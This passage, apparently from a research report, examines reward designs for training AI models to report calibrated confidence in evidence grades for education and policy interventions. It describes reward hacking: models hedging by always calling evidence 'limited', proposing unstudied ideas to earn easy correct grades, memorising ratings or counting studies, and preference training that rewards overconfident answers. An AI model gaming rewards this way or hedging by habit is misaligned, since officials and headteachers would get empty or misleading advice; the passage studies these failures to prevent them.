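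| Approach | Toolkit grade | Honest model: insufficient / limited / solid (%) | Honest reward | Always "limited" | Always "solid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and self-regulation | Solid | 5 / 20 / 75 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Homework | Limited | 10 / 60 / 30 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Setting and streaming | Limited | 10 / 50 / 40 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| School uniform | Insufficient | 70 / 25 / 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
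| Average | | | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The honest model scores highest, although it is never certain. Blanket confidence scores lowest, mainly because "solid" is two grades too high for school uniform. Blanket hedging scores higher than its usefulness justifies. A model that called all evidence limited would be right about homework and setting, but a headteacher would learn nothing from its caution, because it would describe the evidence for metacognition in the same way. A model could hedge more subtly by giving the average mix of grades every time (25, 50 and 25 per cent), which would score 0.81.

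Blanket hedging scores better when most approaches have limited evidence. If 90 of 100 approaches had limited evidence, 5 insufficient and 5 solid, a model that always said "limited" would earn 0.95, the same as the honest model in the table. Developers could prevent this by training on similar numbers of approaches from each grade, though the model would then learn the wrong base rate and might need recalibrating on a realistic mix. They should also report results separately for each grade, because caution can easily become a habit, as it did under the econometrician prompt in the policy exam.

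### When the model chooses what to suggest

In that example the tester names each approach, but in open-ended advice the model picks the interventions. A reward for correct grades alone would therefore recreate the flaw that Tan and colleagues found. The easiest way to earn that reward would be to give worthless advice, by proposing something nobody has studied, such as painting classrooms a particular colour, and correctly stating with complete confidence that the evidence is insufficient.

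The same fix should work here. Let c be 1 if the database rates a suggestion as well supported and 0 otherwise, let q be the model's confidence that it is well supported, and use the reward from Damani and colleagues. If a suggestion has probability p of being well supported, a model that reports its confidence honestly expects a reward of p². The expected reward is 0.81 for a suggestion with a 90 per cent chance of being well supported, 0.04 for one with a 20 per cent chance, and 0 for an obviously untested idea. The model therefore gets more reward by suggesting approaches with good evidence and by being honest about the others.

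Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extend this reward to several answers at once in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. The model lists a fixed number of different answers with a confidence for each, earns a point for every right one, and loses the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. On a medical task where several diagnoses could fit a patient, they compared one list of three with three separate attempts by a model trained to give single answers. The list contained more correct diagnoses and used less than half as much text, but its first diagnosis was right 43 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for the single-answer model.

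A list of interventions has the same structure, but this reward would cause two problems. A model would have no reason to mention promising but untested programmes, which an official might want to pilot, so the prompt would have to ask for those separately. The reward would also favour the same few safe suggestions in every answer, and most models already repeat themselves too much.

### Ratings learned by heart and marked wrongly

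The Toolkit is so small that a model trained on it repeatedly could memorize every rating and earn almost full marks without learning to judge evidence. Testers would have to keep some approaches out of training, along with other databases' pages on them. Conservation Evidence would be a better training source because it is far larger and includes many actions with no studies.

Developers could also hide an approach's name and describe only its studies, so that the model has to work out the grade from them. But because padlocks depend partly on the number of studies, a model could earn a good reward mainly by counting studies. Training on several databases with different rules, and telling the model which rule applies, should make counting less effective.

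Wrong labels would teach a model to state the wrong confidence, because it learns to predict how its answers will be marked rather than whether they are right. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 that automatic matching had marked wrong were right. They did not choose the responses at random, so the overall error rate is probably different. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and the marking program rejects a tenth of its right answers, training rewards it most for stating 81 per cent confidence.

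Evidence ratings are also subject to the copying errors and expert disagreements described earlier. A developer could reduce the damage by leaving disputed ratings out of training, or by having several reviewers grade the evidence and using the spread of their grades as the training target.

### People who like a firm answer

Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, which could undo the effect of a reward that penalises wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* asserts that this kind of training rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and raters add an average of b points to any firm answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward for answering is 2p − 1 + b, which is higher than the reward for abstaining when p is above (1 −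 b)/2. A bonus of 0.4 lowers that threshold from 50 to 30 per cent.

The bias could be stronger in policy advice than in trivia. The local government employees in Spohn and colleagues' experiment cared a great deal about effect size and hardly at all about the quality of the evaluation. If people like them rated a model's answers, they would probably prefer "tutoring adds five months" to a version that also discussed the trials. Raters who could see the evidence grade and were told to penalize overstatement might choose differently. Developers should also check calibration again after every later stage of training.

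Even when a model's estimate is well calibrated, the words it uses to report it may mislead the reader. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts about subjects such as floods and cancer. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the forecast was. They usually chose the same phrases when asked again, but the order of their phrases often didn't match the order of the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving the models exact figures instead of raw samples didn't solve the problem.

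The test of certainty was demanding because the simulated forecasts were all fairly precise, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points. A sensible person might have called most of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalized models for leaving phrases unused. Even so, the study shows that developers can't assume a model will turn a good probability into suitable words. A reward for evidence grades should score both the sentence a headteacher will read and the number at the end.

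### New topics

Confidence training often loses much of its value on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues reduced calibration error to 0.03 on HotpotQA, but on other tests it fell only to 0.21, which is still high. In the study by Jenane and colleagues, the Brier reward worked fairly well on trivia, but on mathematics it left calibration error at 33 per cent, about the same as before training. Their graded target reduced that error to 3 per cent. In the abstention study, every method lost points on NQ-Open, so a program that never answered would have done better. Both question sets in that study were short factual quizzes in English, so they differed much less than school programmes and homelessness do.

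A model trained on the Toolkit might therefore grade teaching methods well and still misjudge the evidence on rent subsidies. The estimator that Tayebi Arasteh trained on medical claims fell almost to chance when tested on a new grading system. Most of the training results above also come from small open models, and larger ones may transfer better. A developer could check this cheaply by training a model on education and conservation ratings, then testing it on the Youth Endowment Fund's ratings of ways to prevent violence. If the model did no better than always giving the same rating, having it look up the ratings would be safer than trusting its training.
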